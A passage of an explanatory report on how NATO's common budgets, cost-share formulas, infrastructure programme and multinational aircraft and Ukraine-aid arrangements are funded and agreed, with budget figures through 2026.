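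1. The military commands and other "budget holders" list what they need over the next five years and estimate the cost. For the NSIP, so do the host nations, meaning the countries or NATO agencies that carry out the projects. NATO's civilian staff do the same for the civil budget.
2. The Military Committee, made up of senior officers from the member states, judges whether the military requests are valid and what risk NATO would run by leaving some out. The Budget Committee and the Investment Committee examine the money.
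3. The Resource Policy and Planning Board, the members' senior committee on common funding, compares the requests with what members are willing to pay. It recommends a ceiling for each budget for the coming year, planning figures for the four years after that and an indicative figure for one more.
4. The Council approves the ceilings, usually in July. It only "notes" the later figures, which leaves members free to change them.
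5. Staff prepare detailed estimates under the ceilings, and the Council adopts the civil and military budgets in December.

For 2025 the commands asked for €2,459.2 million from the military budget, and the Military Committee accepted the full list as valid. But the board recommended €2,317.7 million, almost 6 percent less. This amount matched a path for common funding that the members' leaders had endorsed at their 2022 Madrid summit. The budget holders had offered to leave €7.7 million of requirements unfunded and accept the operational risk, and the Military Committee was prepared to raise this to €38.2 million. Both figures are far below the €141.5 million gap, so the commands presumably had to postpone or trim much else.

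New requests arrived after the commands had submitted their lists. The largest was for a new mission to coordinate training and military aid for Ukraine, which needed €39.8 million from the military budget and €50 million from the NSIP. Others included a cyber defence centre and extra staff for the command structure. Together the late requests could have cost the military budget another €87.8 million and put total requests about 10 percent above the ceiling. The board proposed reshuffling priorities, using money left over from earlier years, or granting supplementary funds for the Ukraine mission. It was more generous with the civil budget, accepting up to €15.1 million above the Madrid path so that NATO could expand its office in Ukraine.

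The Council decides these matters without a vote, often through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless at least one member objects before a deadline. For example, a cover note that NATO (2015) published with an audit of the NSIP shows that the deputy secretary general circulated the papers on Monday 8 June and told members he would treat the recommendations as agreed unless he heard otherwise by six o'clock on Thursday evening.

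Infrastructure projects still need approval after the ceiling is set. The Council approves large packages of projects, and the Investment Committee approves smaller and more urgent ones on its own authority. In 2024 the Council approved €3.58 billion of work and the committee €0.69 billion. The host nation then designs the project and asks the committee to authorise the money. NATO asks members for contributions based on host nations' spending forecasts, and adjusts later requests if the hosts spend less. When the host finishes the work, NATO inspects and audits it before closing the project.

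### Ceilings, budgets and money spent

The ceiling, adopted budget and actual spending for NATO's common funding are different amounts, though news reports tend to give a single figure. The 2025 ceilings and budgets are as follows, in millions of euros.

| | Recommended ceiling, July 2024 | Budget adopted in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil budget | 462.5 | 483.3 |
| Military budget | 2,317.7 | about 2,370 |
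| NSIP | 1,722.5 | (works from its ceiling) |

The adopted budgets, announced that December (NATO, 2024), are higher than their ceilings. The civil budget is higher because its ceiling applies to what members pay in, and NATO has some other money to spend. The Budget Committee's recommendations kept members' contributions at exactly €462.5 million and drew partly on funds left unspent from earlier budgets (NATO, 2024). In the military budget, supplementary money for Ukraine and leftover funds for the new centres probably explain most of the difference.

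The €4.6 billion usually quoted for common funding in 2025 is the sum of the two adopted budgets and the NSIP ceiling. The budgets are detailed spending plans, but the ceiling is only the most NATO might request, and actual spending can fall well below it. In 2024 the NSIP ceiling was €1,324.4 million, but NATO called in €1,000.2 million and spent €996.1 million, so members kept about a quarter of what they had agreed to pay.

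### Larger budgets and a €27 billion fuel network

In July 2025 the Council agreed ceilings for 2026 totalling €5.3 billion (NATO, 2025). On 16 December the members set the civil budget at €528.2 million and the military budget at €2.42 billion (NATO, 2025). That leaves roughly €2.35 billion for the NSIP, more than twice what the programme spent in 2024.

These figures also show that the plans are only loosely binding. In 2024 the board provisionally planned a military budget of €2.77 billion for 2026, about €350 million more than the Council eventually adopted. Its indicative figures for 2030, which nobody has promised to pay, came to €11.2 billion for the three budgets together, two and a half times the 2025 ceilings, with more than half for the NSIP.

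The members agreed a ceiling of €6.5 billion for 2027, 23 percent above 2026. The detailed budgets, which may be lower, are due in December 2026, since the Council adopted those for the two previous years in mid-December.

At the same meeting, on 22 July 2026, the Council approved a €27 billion plan for fuel. According to NATO, it will modernise the alliance's storage and distribution network and add facilities, including pipelines, in the eastern and south-eastern members. It is a good example of the "over and above" principle, because a pipeline across several countries is mainly useful to armies from elsewhere. The sum is very large for the NSIP, which spent €39.9 billion in total between its start in 1951 and the end of 2024, though much of that was spent when money was worth more.

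The plan nearly missed the meeting. Jack (2026), in *NATO seals €27B overhaul of Cold War-era fuel network*, reported that Türkiye had tried at the last minute to hold up the compromise and then dropped its opposition. He relied on two NATO diplomats who spoke anonymously because the talks were secret. Türkiye's share of the common budgets in 2024 was 4.6 percent, but its consent counted for as much as that of the United States. It also had no obvious reason to dislike shared infrastructure in general. By the end of 2023 Türkiye had paid about €0.6 billion into the NSIP over the years and received €4.6 billion for projects it carried out, according to NATO (2024). (Receipts of this kind are not profit, since the host has to build something with them, but it usually gets the jobs and the facility.)

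### How members agreed on the shares

For most of its history, NATO had no real formula for dividing its common costs. In 1952 the United States, Britain and France each paid 22.5 percent, and the other members paid according to their means. Three years later, the members based future contributions to the civil and military budgets on what each had paid on average in the past, and agreed to stop reviewing them every year. After that, shares changed mostly in response to particular events. France left the military command in 1966 and cut its payments, so the others' shares rose. Spain joined in 1982 and had to negotiate its share. In 1994 Canada decided on its own to halve its contribution to infrastructure, and several European members divided the shortfall among themselves.

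Members reviewed the infrastructure shares more often. They considered each country's ability to pay, its use of the facilities, the business construction brought it, its other contributions to defence, and "various political and economic factors". NATO tried to turn this list into objective guidelines, but members could not reach consensus on any. In 1998 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, concluded that members essentially set their shares by negotiation.

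In 2005 NATO adopted a formula for dividing the bill based on gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents, including what they earn abroad. It averages GNI at current prices with GNI at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. If a country's income is 100 at market exchange rates and 180 after the adjustment, it counts as 140. Poorer members, where prices tend to be lower, therefore count as somewhat larger than they would at market rates. The formula also uses a two-year rolling average to reduce the effect of a single recession on everyone's bill. Members phased it in over ten years from January 2006.

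The largest member stayed outside the formula. The United States negotiated a limit on its share at the existing level, and the formula divided only what was left:

cost share = (100 − US share) × (country's GNI ÷ GNI of all members except the United States)

Members also agreed that the American share would fall in proportion whenever a new country joined.

The United States would have paid a far higher share if contributions had been based on economic size alone. In 2003, it paid 23.8 percent of the infrastructure programme and Germany paid 19.8 percent. The Congressional Research Service calculated that, based on GDP alone, the American share would have been 53.6 percent and the German share 9.8 percent. Relative to the size of its economy, Germany was paying about four and a half times as much as the United States. The usual justification is that the United States has security commitments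 all over the world, which negotiators reportedly took into account. It also spends much more on its own forces, although not all of them serve the alliance.

In November 2019 the members lowered the American share again. AFP's *US to cut spending on NATO budget, Germany to pay more* (2019) described the change as an attempt to appease President Trump before a summit. The American share fell from 22.1 percent to 16.35 percent, and Germany's rose from 14.8 percent to the same figure. Most other allies also agreed to pay more, under a deal that SIPRI dates to 2021–24. France refused and kept its share at 10.5 percent. Diplomats told AFP that the French thought Trump and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had devised the change without properly consulting the other allies.

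The American share then fell again automatically as new members joined. NATO's *Cost share arrangements* puts the American and German shares at 15.8813 percent each from March 2024, after Sweden joined. North Macedonia, Finland and Sweden had become members since the 2019 deal, and together they took on 2.9 percent of the bill. Reducing the 16.35 percent agreed in 2019 by 2.9 percent gives 15.87 percent, so the newcomers account for practically the whole change. The same calculation takes France's share from 10.5 to 10.19 percent, which was its actual share.

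Full Fact reports that the American and German shares both dropped to 14.9 percent at the start of 2026. No country has joined since Sweden, so new members cannot explain this latest cut, and the existing members must have agreed to it. The cut saves each country about €52 million a year at the 2026 ceilings, but the budgets have grown so much that the American bill still rose from about €730 million in 2025 to €790 million. At the old 22.1 percent share, it would have been about €1,170 million. Despite its lower share, the United States threatened in June 2026 to make its payments conditional.

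### What three members pay per euro of income

The United States and Germany contribute equal shares, but Germany's is much larger relative to its economy. The table uses 2024, when common funding was €3.79 billion on paper, and includes Belgium as a smaller member. It uses rounded GDP figures in place of GNI, which differs from GDP by only a few percent in these three countries.

| | Cost share | Payment | Size of economy | Payment per €1 million of income |
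|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.88% | €602m | €27,000bn | €22 |
| Germany | 15.88% | €602m | €4,300bn | €140 |
| Belgium | 2.04% | €78m | €613bn | €126 |

Germany paid more than six times as much as the United States for each euro of income. In 2026 the payments are larger, but the ratio is still about six, because the two countries pay identical shares and the American economy is about six times as large. Belgium pays roughly what the formula assigns an ordinary European member, relative to income. Germany pays a little more than that, probably because its share was set to match that of the United States.

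These sums are small. Germany contributes €140 per million euros of GDP, compared with the €20,000 per million it must spend on its own defence to meet the 2 percent target.

The bills are also slow to reflect the published shares. In 2024 the United States paid €197 million of the €1,000 million that NATO called in for infrastructure, or 19.7 percent, compared with its published share of 15.88 percent. It had paid 21.6 percent in 2022 and 20.7 percent in 2023. A plausible explanation is that NATO bills older projects at the percentages in force when members approved them, so a new share takes years to have its full effect. Anyone who negotiates a lower share for a programme like this may therefore not get the whole saving at once.

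Some of the money also goes back to the countries that contribute it. Germany paid €160 million into the programme in 2024 and received €147 million for projects it was carrying out. Lithuania paid €2.4 million and received €53 million, while Spain paid €56 million and received nothing. These flows change from year to year with the construction schedule, but a government that expects a new airfield has more reason to accept its percentage than one that does not.

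### How the split affects the total

The two-country example from the discussion of free-riding can show how cost shares influence the size of a budget. The larger country has an income of 100 and the smaller an income of 40, and each would like to devote 5 percent of its income to defence. This time they fund a common budget. If a country pays a share s of a budget B, it judges the result by

(income − s × B)^0.95 × B^0.05

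It does best when its payment, s × B, equals 5 percent of its income. The budget it wants is therefore

B = 0.05 × income ÷ s

A country with a low share relative to its income wants a large budget, because every euro it contributes brings in a lot of money from other countries. If two countries decide by consensus, either can refuse to go higher, so the budget stops at the lower of their preferred totals.

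| Larger pays | Smaller pays | Larger wants | Smaller wants | Budget under consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (in line with income) | 29% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 5.6 | 20 | 5.6 |

When the two countries' shares follow income, both want a common budget of 7, which is also the efficient amount. When they split the bill equally, the larger wants 10, but the smaller will not agree to more than 4. Charging the larger country more than its income share also shrinks the budget, because it then refuses to go higher.

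The equal split leaves both countries worse off than necessary. At a budget of 4, the larger country would give up 1.29 of its other consumption for one more unit, and the smaller would give up 0.50, while the unit costs 1. The larger could offer to pay about 72 percent of everything above 4. Both would then want a total of about 7, and both would gain. This is Olson and Zeckhauser's marginal cost sharing again, applied to an existing budget. NATO's common budgets don't set different shares for additional spending in this way, although willing members can pay for extra equipment through joint programmes.

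The result depends on the budget growing step by step, with either country able to stop further increases. If a refusal meant no budget at all, the smaller country would accept much more than 4. A member's veto is therefore stronger when refusing a new agreement leaves last year's budget in place than when it leaves no budget.

It also depends on neither country buying the item by itself. In the earlier version of the example, the larger country spent 5 on defence even when its ally spent nothing, so the smaller had no reason to share the cost of something it would get for free. The "over and above" principle partly guards against this. If common money goes only to things that no member would reasonably pay for alone, members choose between a shared facility and none.

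### Whether consensus holds NATO's budgets down

NATO resembles the equal-split case, with the United States as the larger country. Because the United States pays much less per euro of income than Germany or Belgium, the model predicts that it will press for bigger common budgets while the Europeans resist.

The evidence for this is thin. The US Defense Department has pointed out that the NSIP pays for projects that the United States would otherwise have to fund alone or cancel. But in the 1990s Congress cut the department's request for the programme so deeply that NATO could not consider many specifically American projects. Legislators apparently looked at the size of the American payment and cared little about how much allied money came with it. Countries also value the same project differently, whereas the model gives them identical tastes. A pipeline in Romania is worth more to Romania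 than to the United States, whatever share each pays.

Budgets also did not shrink when the 2019 deal raised most European members' cost shares. The NSIP ceiling rose from €710 million in 2021 to €1,722.5 million in 2025. The obvious reason is Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In the model, a threat that doubled the share of income each country wanted to spend would double both preferred budgets, from 10 and 4 to 20 and 8, and the budget agreed by consensus would be 8. The total can therefore rise even if the split gets worse, so the growth since 2022 neither confirms nor refutes the model.

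A more direct check is whether NATO spends what its members allow. If vetoes were holding the budget down, NATO should use up the NSIP's ceiling every year and ask for more. The programme's ten-year record, in millions of euros, is below.

| Year | Ceiling | Called from members | Spent | Planned spending on approved projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 700 | 495 | 595 | 867 |
| 2016 | 690 | 532 | 509 | 885 |
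| 2017 | 655 | 418 | 418 | 955 |
| 2018 | 700 | 662 | 654 | 1,147 |
| 2019 | 700 | 522 | 557 | 999 |
| 2020 | 710 | 659 | 636 | 1,342 |
| 2021 | 710 | 720 | 714 | 1,461 |
| 2022 | 790 | 785 | 780 | 1,210 |
| 2023 | 1,000 | 995 | 979 | 1,219 |
| 2024 | 1,324 | 1,000 | 996 | 1,244 |

From 2015 to 2020 NATO called in less than the ceiling every year, and 79 percent of it over the six years. Calls reached the ceiling in 2021, 2022 and 2023 (an accounting adjustment took the 2021 figure slightly over), so the ceiling may well have been the constraint in those years. Members then raised it by almost a third for 2024, but the amount called hardly changed. Over the whole decade, host nations planned to spend €11.3 billion on projects that members had already approved, but spent €6.8 billion, about 60 percent.

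NATO's auditors had found the same pattern earlier. NATO's *Transparency and accountability* (2025) explains that members set up the International Board of Auditors for NATO in 1953 to assure them that the organisation uses their money properly. The auditors examined the NSIP in 2014, and the resource board's published reply summarises their findings. Annual spending between 2010 and 2014 was about 19 percent below the adjusted ceilings and forecasts. Two-thirds of the 156 projects due for authorisation in 2014 missed their milestones. In the 21 projects the auditors reviewed more closely, the latest cost estimates were about a third above the original ones, mainly because the projects had grown.

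The auditors blamed weak accountability. Host nations struggled to estimate costs and schedules, and the NATO office that screened their submissions had not checked whether the schedules were realistic. The military commands gave incomplete reports on what delays would mean. The Investment Committee could not control the process effectively, and nobody had much power to enforce deadlines. Enforcement was bound to be awkward, since many host nations are governments that also sit on the committee.

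The resource board accepted the criticism, said the shortcomings were "well known within NATO", and demanded credible results by mid-2016. The results did not come in time, and in 2017 the programme spent 44 percent of what host nations had planned, the lowest figure of the decade. By then, according to *NATO Governance and Delivery of Commonly Funded Capabilities*, leaders had asked for another reform at their 2016 Warsaw summit, and the secretary general had appointed senior experts to review the whole process. The share rose to 80 percent in both 2023 and 2024, but it is hard to tell how much the reforms contributed, because the planned amounts also fell after 2021.

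NATO's own agencies are a large part of the remaining problem. In 2024 spending fell €119 million short of what host nations had forecast for that year, and the two agencies that handle procurement and communications systems accounted for €98 million of the shortfall. So for infrastructure, slow delivery has limited spending more often than reluctance to pay. The military budget is different, because the Council set its ceiling below the requests its own military advisers had endorsed, and running costs such as fuel and salaries do not fall years behind schedule as construction does.

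Consensus might still contribute to the delays, because the members' committees have to agree at several points before a project gets its money. The auditors' figures don't distinguish delays caused by committees from delays caused by builders.

The gap between approval and spending is growing. At the end of 2023 the NSIP's projects still had €8.3 billion left to spend. A year later they had €12.6 billion, almost thirteen years of work at the 2024 pace. These figures predate the €27 billion fuel plan. Raising the ceiling will not speed up the programme unless the host nations and agencies build faster.

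Outsiders can follow only part of this. NATO publishes budget totals, cost shares and the NSIP accounts every year, but SIPRI found that the resource board had released summaries of its annual reports only for 2015 and 2017, and that NATO publishes no annual financial report like those of the EU and the World Bank. At the end of 2024, 39 percent of the auditors' posts were vacant, according to NATO (2025). Of the NSIP audits that host nations requested, the auditors had scheduled only 12 percent within a year of the request, against a target of 90 percent. Some projects stay open for decades, and those from 1994 still had about €40 million left to spend thirty years later.

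## Paying for shared equipment among willing members

Under joint funding, a NATO member that wants tanker aircraft can split the bill with a few allies that have the same need, without asking all 32 members to pay. This avoids the yearly negotiation over common funding ceilings, and members that do not want the equipment cannot block or delay the purchase. However, some countries may benefit without paying, and a large contributor can withdraw.

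Davis explains in *NATO's Budget and Finances* that the participating countries choose the requirements, priorities and funding arrangements themselves. They usually write the terms into a memorandum of understanding. Countries outside the agreement pay nothing and have no say in how the programme works.

Programmes differ in how far they can limit their benefits to the countries that pay. If a country buys 500 hours a year on a cargo aircraft, the group can refuse to give it more. Economists call this kind of transport service a club good, because members share it but can exclude outsiders. A radar aircraft that spots a missile heading for Lithuania helps Lithuania whether or not Lithuania paid for the aircraft. Free-riding is therefore a much smaller problem for transport than for surveillance.

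### AWACS: some members buy, all members pay to fly

NATO's Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) is a fleet of radar aircraft that watch the sky from high altitude and direct friendly fighters. The 14 Boeing E-3A aircraft have been in service since 1982, according to FW MAG's *NATO unveils GLOBALEYE and MQ-4C TRITON buys at Ankara Summit* (2026). They are based at Geilenkirchen in Germany and are among the few military assets that NATO itself owns and operates.

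Members pay for the fleet in several ways. Davis writes that 16 countries fund the programme as full members of its management organisation. They also cover the cost of modernising the aircraft, for which NATO signed a $1 billion contract with Boeing in 2019. All 32 members pay the operating costs through the common military budget. Britain contributes in kind, by making its own AWACS aircraft available to NATO. (In-kind contributions can lapse, though. The Royal Air Force retired those aircraft in 2021, before their replacements were ready.)

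Because NATO publishes so little about joint programmes, outsiders cannot tell whether the 16 divide their costs fairly.

The aircraft fly NATO missions, so the countries that pay for them do not get flying hours in return. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, noted that the aircraft have deployed to places as far apart as northern Norway and southern Türkiye. Members outside the group of 16 get the same warning of an attack as members inside it, but they help to pay for fuel and maintenance, which limits how much they can free-ride. The 16 also have a say in managing the programme, which may be part of the reason they pay for more than they need to.

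### The C-17 group: a time-share for cargo aircraft

The Strategic Airlift Capability is a group of 12 countries that operates three Boeing C-17s, large long-range transport aircraft, from Pápa in Hungary. Its members are Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden and the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Team Airlift* compares the group to a time-share scheme for business jets. Each country signs up for a number of flying hours a year, and those that buy more have more staff in the unit.

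According to the U.S. Air Force's *NATO forces a step closer to obtaining C-17s*, members pay the purchase cost up front and operating costs at the end of each year. They request flights from a planning team at Pápa and can trade hours. The team leaves some time free for emergencies.

In 2013 the group's target was 3,165 hours a year, according to *Heavy Airlift Wing C-17s reach 12,000 flight hours* (Tuokko, 2013). The United States had 1,000 hours, according to *Boeing C-17A Globemaster III* (Avrosys, 2010), a page on an aviation enthusiast's site. Sweden had 550, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Airlift Capability C-17* gives 500 for the Netherlands. If those figures all applied in the same year, three countries held about 65 percent of the hours, and the other nine averaged about 124 each.

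The American share would be about a third. That is far below the United States' share of the members' combined income, but the gap matters much less here than it does for the common budgets, because a country that pays for a third of the hours can use a third of them.

Each country also decides how to use its hours. It can fly supplies to a NATO operation or support a domestic mission, and the commander at Pápa can object only if the flight would be unsafe for the crew or aircraft. This freedom makes a shared fleet attractive to governments that do not want allies to judge their missions. It also means that the C-17 group's membership does not have to match NATO's. Finland and Sweden were founding members of the group about 15 years before they joined the alliance.

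Buying a share makes most sense for countries that need a large aircraft only occasionally. Avrosys notes that one or two aircraft of this size would have cost Sweden a huge amount. A country that needs 100 flying hours a year would leave its own C-17 on the ground almost all the time.

### The A330 tankers: costs in proportion to hours

Fighters that refuel in the air can stay on patrol longer, but European countries had long lacked enough tankers. The Netherlands and Luxembourg started the Multinational MRTT (multi-role tanker transport) Fleet to fill part of the gap. Its aircraft are Airbus A330s that can refuel other aircraft, carry passengers and cargo, or evacuate the wounded. NATO owns the fleet, and the NATO Support and Procurement Agency (NSPA) manages it.

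Members of the tanker fleet share its costs in proportion to the flying hours they commit to, according to Defence Industry Europe's *A key asset for European strategic autonomy*. NSPA's *Multinational Multi-Role Tanker Transport Fleet* (2023) gives the hours for the six members at the time, which can be used to calculate their shares.

| Member in July 2023 | Flying hours a year | Share of hours and costs |
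|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5,500 | 50.0% |
| Belgium | 2,100 | 19.1% |
| Netherlands | 2,000 | 18.2% |
| Luxembourg | 1,200 | 10.9% |
| Norway | 100 | 0.9% |
| Czechia | 100 | 0.9% |
| Total | 11,000 | 100% |

The total hours committed determine the size of the fleet. Oppelaar reports in *NATO's Multinational MRTT Unit* that members may order one more aircraft for every 1,100 hours added to the programme, so the 11,000 hours in the table match the ten aircraft then on order. The defence publisher Janes reported that the group needed a ninth aircraft when Luxembourg raised its commitment from 200 hours to 1,200. Unlike in NATO's infrastructure fund, the countries that want more capacity pay for it, so other members' bills need not rise.

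Norway's 100 hours amount to one eleventh of an aircraft, a share it could not buy from a manufacturer on its own. A bigger share is expensive even with pooling. Janes put the cost of Danish membership, with a share equivalent to two aircraft, at about 7.4 billion kroner ($1.07 billion) for 2025 to 2033. If Denmark got 2,200 hours in each of those nine years, it would pay roughly $54,000 an hour. The actual hourly cost is probably higher, since it takes time to build up to a full share.

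Three more countries have joined since 2023, first Sweden and Denmark and then Finland, at the Ankara summit in July 2026. Airbus' *A330 Multinational MRTT Fleet* (2026) reports that NATO declared the fleet fully operational early in 2026, and expected the tenth aircraft in September 2026 and the twelfth by 2029. It also calls the programme a proven model, but Airbus sells the aircraft, so the three new members are better evidence that the arrangement works. However, the fleet was late. Around the end of 2022, Oppelaar expected it to be fully operational in the summer of 2024.

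A country that buys hours can refuel an aircraft from the tanker only if that combination of tanker and receiving aircraft has a technical clearance, which the countries operating each aircraft must both grant. In late 2022 the new tankers had only about 30 percent of the clearances of the Dutch tanker they replaced. Non-members can also get hours by trading services with members through a cashless exchange system, and Oppelaar suggested that they use some of those hours for the test flights that clearances require.

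The meter also measures flying time rather than who benefits from it. The tankers have supported fighters patrolling NATO's eastern border since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hours spent this way make the border countries safer, including those that have bought none, such as Poland, which is not a member of the fleet. Luxembourg has no fighters to refuel and an economy about a fiftieth the size of Germany's, yet it took more than a fifth as many hours. It was probably buying them more as a contribution to the alliance than as a service for itself.

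### PURL: paying for American weapons for Ukraine

Countries sometimes pay for equipment that goes entirely to others. NATO's trust funds collect voluntary contributions from members and partner countries for a particular purpose. The Comprehensive Assistance Package for Ukraine, for example, uses one to supply the country with medical equipment, clothing, fuel and communications gear.

The Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL), which NATO and the United States set up in the summer of 2025, applies the same voluntary principle to weapons. Ukraine identifies what it needs most urgently from American suppliers, especially air-defence missiles and ammunition. NATO's military command checks the requests, which are then grouped into packages of about $500 million. One or more allies pay for a package, the United States supplies the weapons, and NATO coordinates the delivery.

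No formula sets each member's contribution, and the burden of the first packages fell unevenly. In August 2025 the Netherlands paid for one alone, Denmark, Norway and Sweden shared another, and Germany announced that it would fund a third. The packages were worth roughly the same amount, but the Dutch economy is about a quarter the size of Germany's, so the Netherlands gave around four times as much relative to income. In early December 2025 Rutte said that two-thirds of allies had pledged a total of more than $4 billion, which left about ten members that had pledged nothing. France stayed out that year, preferring to spend its money on European weapons.

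A low contribution to PURL does not show that a country neglects Ukraine, since it may be sending weapons from its own factories or stocks. The better comparison is total aid. In the declaration that NATO's leaders adopted at Ankara on 8 July 2026, they pledged €70 billion in military equipment, assistance and training for Ukraine in 2026, and at least as much in 2027. They also agreed that support must be "equitable", but did not set any country's share. (Whether such aid counts towards a member's spending target is a separate question.)

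An equal split would be a heavy commitment compared with the common budgets. European members and Canada now finance the vast majority of this aid, according to the declaration. If they paid the whole €70 billion in proportion to GDP, each would contribute at most about 0.3 percent of its GDP, based on ICDS figures for their combined defence spending and GDP. Those figures are in 2021 prices, which makes the percentage slightly too high. Belgium's share could be up to €1.9 billion a year, compared with the roughly €78 million it paid into the common budgets in 2024.

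The 1966 model of free-riding fits PURL better than it fits the aircraft fleets. Ukraine receives the weapons and American companies receive much of the money, but any security the paying allies gain from a stronger Ukraine also extends to allies that paid nothing. The group cannot withhold that benefit from allies that don't pay.

| Programme | What sets a member's payment | What the money buys | Can the group exclude non-payers? |
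|---|---|---|---|
| AWACS | Agreed shares for 16 members, plus operating costs from all 32 | Surveillance for the whole alliance | No |
| C-17 group | Flying hours bought | Transport flights for any national purpose | Yes |
| A330 tankers | Flying hours bought | Refuelling and transport flights | Yes, except from the security that others' missions provide |
| PURL | Each government's own choice | Weapons for Ukraine | No |

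### How Hungary stayed out without blocking the others

A group of members can buy a tanker without the other members' approval, but a NATO mission needs consensus. In spring 2024 Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary general, proposed that NATO take over more of the coordination of military aid to Ukraine, along with a five-year, €100 billion package. SIPRI reported that Hungary was already voicing opposition and that it was unclear whether the plan could get consensus.

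Stoltenberg settled the dispute in Budapest in June 2024 with Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time. Hungary would send no personnel, and none of its money would fund the mission. In return, it would not block the other members. NATO's leaders approved the mission at their Washington summit the following month.

The mission's first requests to the common budgets came to about €90 million. Hungary's share would have been less than €1 million, since Belgium paid 2 percent of the common budgets and Hungary's economy is about a third the size of Belgium's. Hungary wanted to stay out of the mission rather than save money, and the other members gave up very little to get its consent.

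Consensus normally lets a member both stay out of a programme and block it for everyone else. The deal separated these two powers. This is reasonable when the objector is small and the others can do the work without it. It would have been much harder to accept if the objector had been Germany, which pays at least 20 times as much as Hungary. There is also a risk that other members will ask for exemptions from things they dislike, until each pays only for what it supports and there is no longer a shared budget.

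The arrangement let the work go ahead. Members funded the Ukraine mission in the 2025 budgets, and Hungary also stayed out of PURL that year. In July 2026 the leaders of all 32 members, including Hungary, endorsed the €70 billion pledge. Their declaration contains no exemption for Hungary, but it describes the support for 2027 as "sovereign commitments" and assigns no national shares, so a government can endorse it and still decide what to give.

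### When a payer leaves

The C-17 group lost members before it had any aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Latvia pulled out and that Czechia and Italy apparently followed at the last minute. Its later article *Croatia in Talks to Join C-17 Partnership* said Italy's withdrawal had put financial pressure on the fleet and suggested that Croatia might relieve some of it. Croatia does not appear in later lists of members.

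One withdrawal raises costs for the remaining members because the base, the core staff and much of the maintenance cost the same however much the aircraft fly. If a country with 500 of the C-17 group's 3,165 hours withdrew and nobody bought its share, each remaining member's part of the fixed costs would rise by about 19 percent. If the United States withdrew its 1,000 hours, the increase would be 46 percent. In the 2023 tanker fleet, a German exit would have doubled the fixed costs for the rest.

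Some governments could not afford such an increase and might leave too, raising the bill again for those that stayed. The C-17 members reduced this danger by taking joint responsibility for maintenance for 30 years. The agreement runs until 2038, and Jennings reported in *SAC to decide on extending Heavy Airlift Wing* that members were considering an extension, possibly with more countries and other types of aircraft. A long commitment protects the remaining members, but it also makes cautious governments less willing to join.

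More recently, in 2023, NATO selected Boeing's E-7 to replace part of its old AWACS fleet, and a group of members planned to buy six. The United States withdrew from the joint purchase in July 2025. That November the Dutch defence ministry announced that the remaining partners had abandoned it because it had lost its strategic and financial basis. The partners were not left with aircraft they could not afford to run, but they had lost two years in replacing a fleet more than 40 years old.

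Countries' decisions about their own forces also affect joint programmes. The United States has historically provided most of NATO's air-to-air refuelling, as Oppelaar notes. Daily Sabah's *NATO taps European giants Airbus, Saab for airlift, AWACS fleet* reported in July 2026 that Washington had reduced its contributions to NATO's defence plans, including refuelling aircraft. An unnamed military official provided these details, which the United States had not published. If the report is right, the shared fleet of 12 tankers has to fill part of a gap that its members did not create, and it is too small to fill all of it.

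### The joint purchases announced at Ankara

NATO's leaders announced more than $50 billion in new procurement at the Ankara summit in July 2026. RANE's *NATO allies unveil billions in defense deals as Ankara summit opens* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the deals unveiled on the first day at about $12 billion. Three multinational aircraft projects make up all of that $12 billion, which is twice NATO's common funding for the year, although members will spend it over many years.

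| Project | Participants | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 Saab GlobalEye radar aircraft, to replace AWACS | Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden | $5 billion |
| Up to 5 Northrop Grumman Triton surveillance drones | Denmark, Finland, Germany, Norway | $2.7 billion |
| Airbus A400M transport fleet | Belgium, Croatia, France, Poland, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom | $4.3 billion |

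These totals could change. NATO had chosen GlobalEye but still had to negotiate a contract with Saab, according to FW MAG. Știrile ProTV's *Mark Rutte anunță consolidarea capacităților de apărare ale NATO*, citing Reuters, reported that Saab's chief executive expected a price of $400 million to $450 million per aircraft. Ten aircraft would then cost $4 billion to $4.5 billion, a little below the figure in the table. Deliveries could begin in 2030 if NATO signed quickly. The Triton buyers had signed a letter of intent.

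The A400M figure is the hardest to interpret. NATO says the project follows the tanker fleet's model, in which countries pool aircraft and share costs. But Daily Sabah reported that the pool would first draw on aircraft that members already operate or have on order, and that it was too early to say whether new orders would follow. Airbus' *NATO paves the way towards a multinational A400M fleet* (2026) lists possible levels of cooperation, from shared maintenance and training to a jointly owned fleet. Some participants already fly the A400M, but Poland and Croatia do not, so the group will have to decide what an existing aircraft is worth as a contribution and what a country without one should pay for access. The tanker fleet largely avoided this problem because its members bought new aircraft together.

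Members also formed new groups to buy air-defence and strike systems for their own forces and for Ukraine. NATO expects these groups to combine orders and speed up deliveries. Buying together can be simpler than sharing a fleet, because each country can keep the equipment it pays for and run it at its own expense.

GlobalEye has no such simple division. NATO announced the 11 buyers together with a separate project in which eight countries, including France, Poland and Türkiye, will cooperate on radar aircraft for their national needs. The United States, a major payer for the old AWACS fleet, is in neither group. If NATO finances the new aircraft as it does the old ones, the 11 will pay to buy them and all 32 members will pay to operate them. The other 21 members would then have to agree every year to a military budget that includes those operating costs.

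## Setting a national spending target and deciding what counts

Shared budgets and joint purchases cover only a small part of what NATO's forces cost. For the rest, members have agreed since 2006 on a share of GDP that each should spend on defence. How much a government has to spend depends on that percentage, which gets most of the attention, but also on how firmly the leaders worded the promise and which payments count towards it.

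### From a guideline to a commitment

James Appathurai, then NATO's spokesman, told reporters on 8 June 2006 that members had committed to "endeavour" to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence. He added that this was "not a hard commitment", only one to work towards, though even that was a first for the alliance. Seven members already met the figure. NATO's communiqué on the day's meetings contains no percentage, only a promise to work for "sufficient resources". Appathurai attributed the 2 percent to a separate guidance document. By that autumn the American ambassador to NATO, Victoria Nuland, was calling it the "unofficial floor", as Techau (2015) recounts in *The Politics of 2 Percent*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe.

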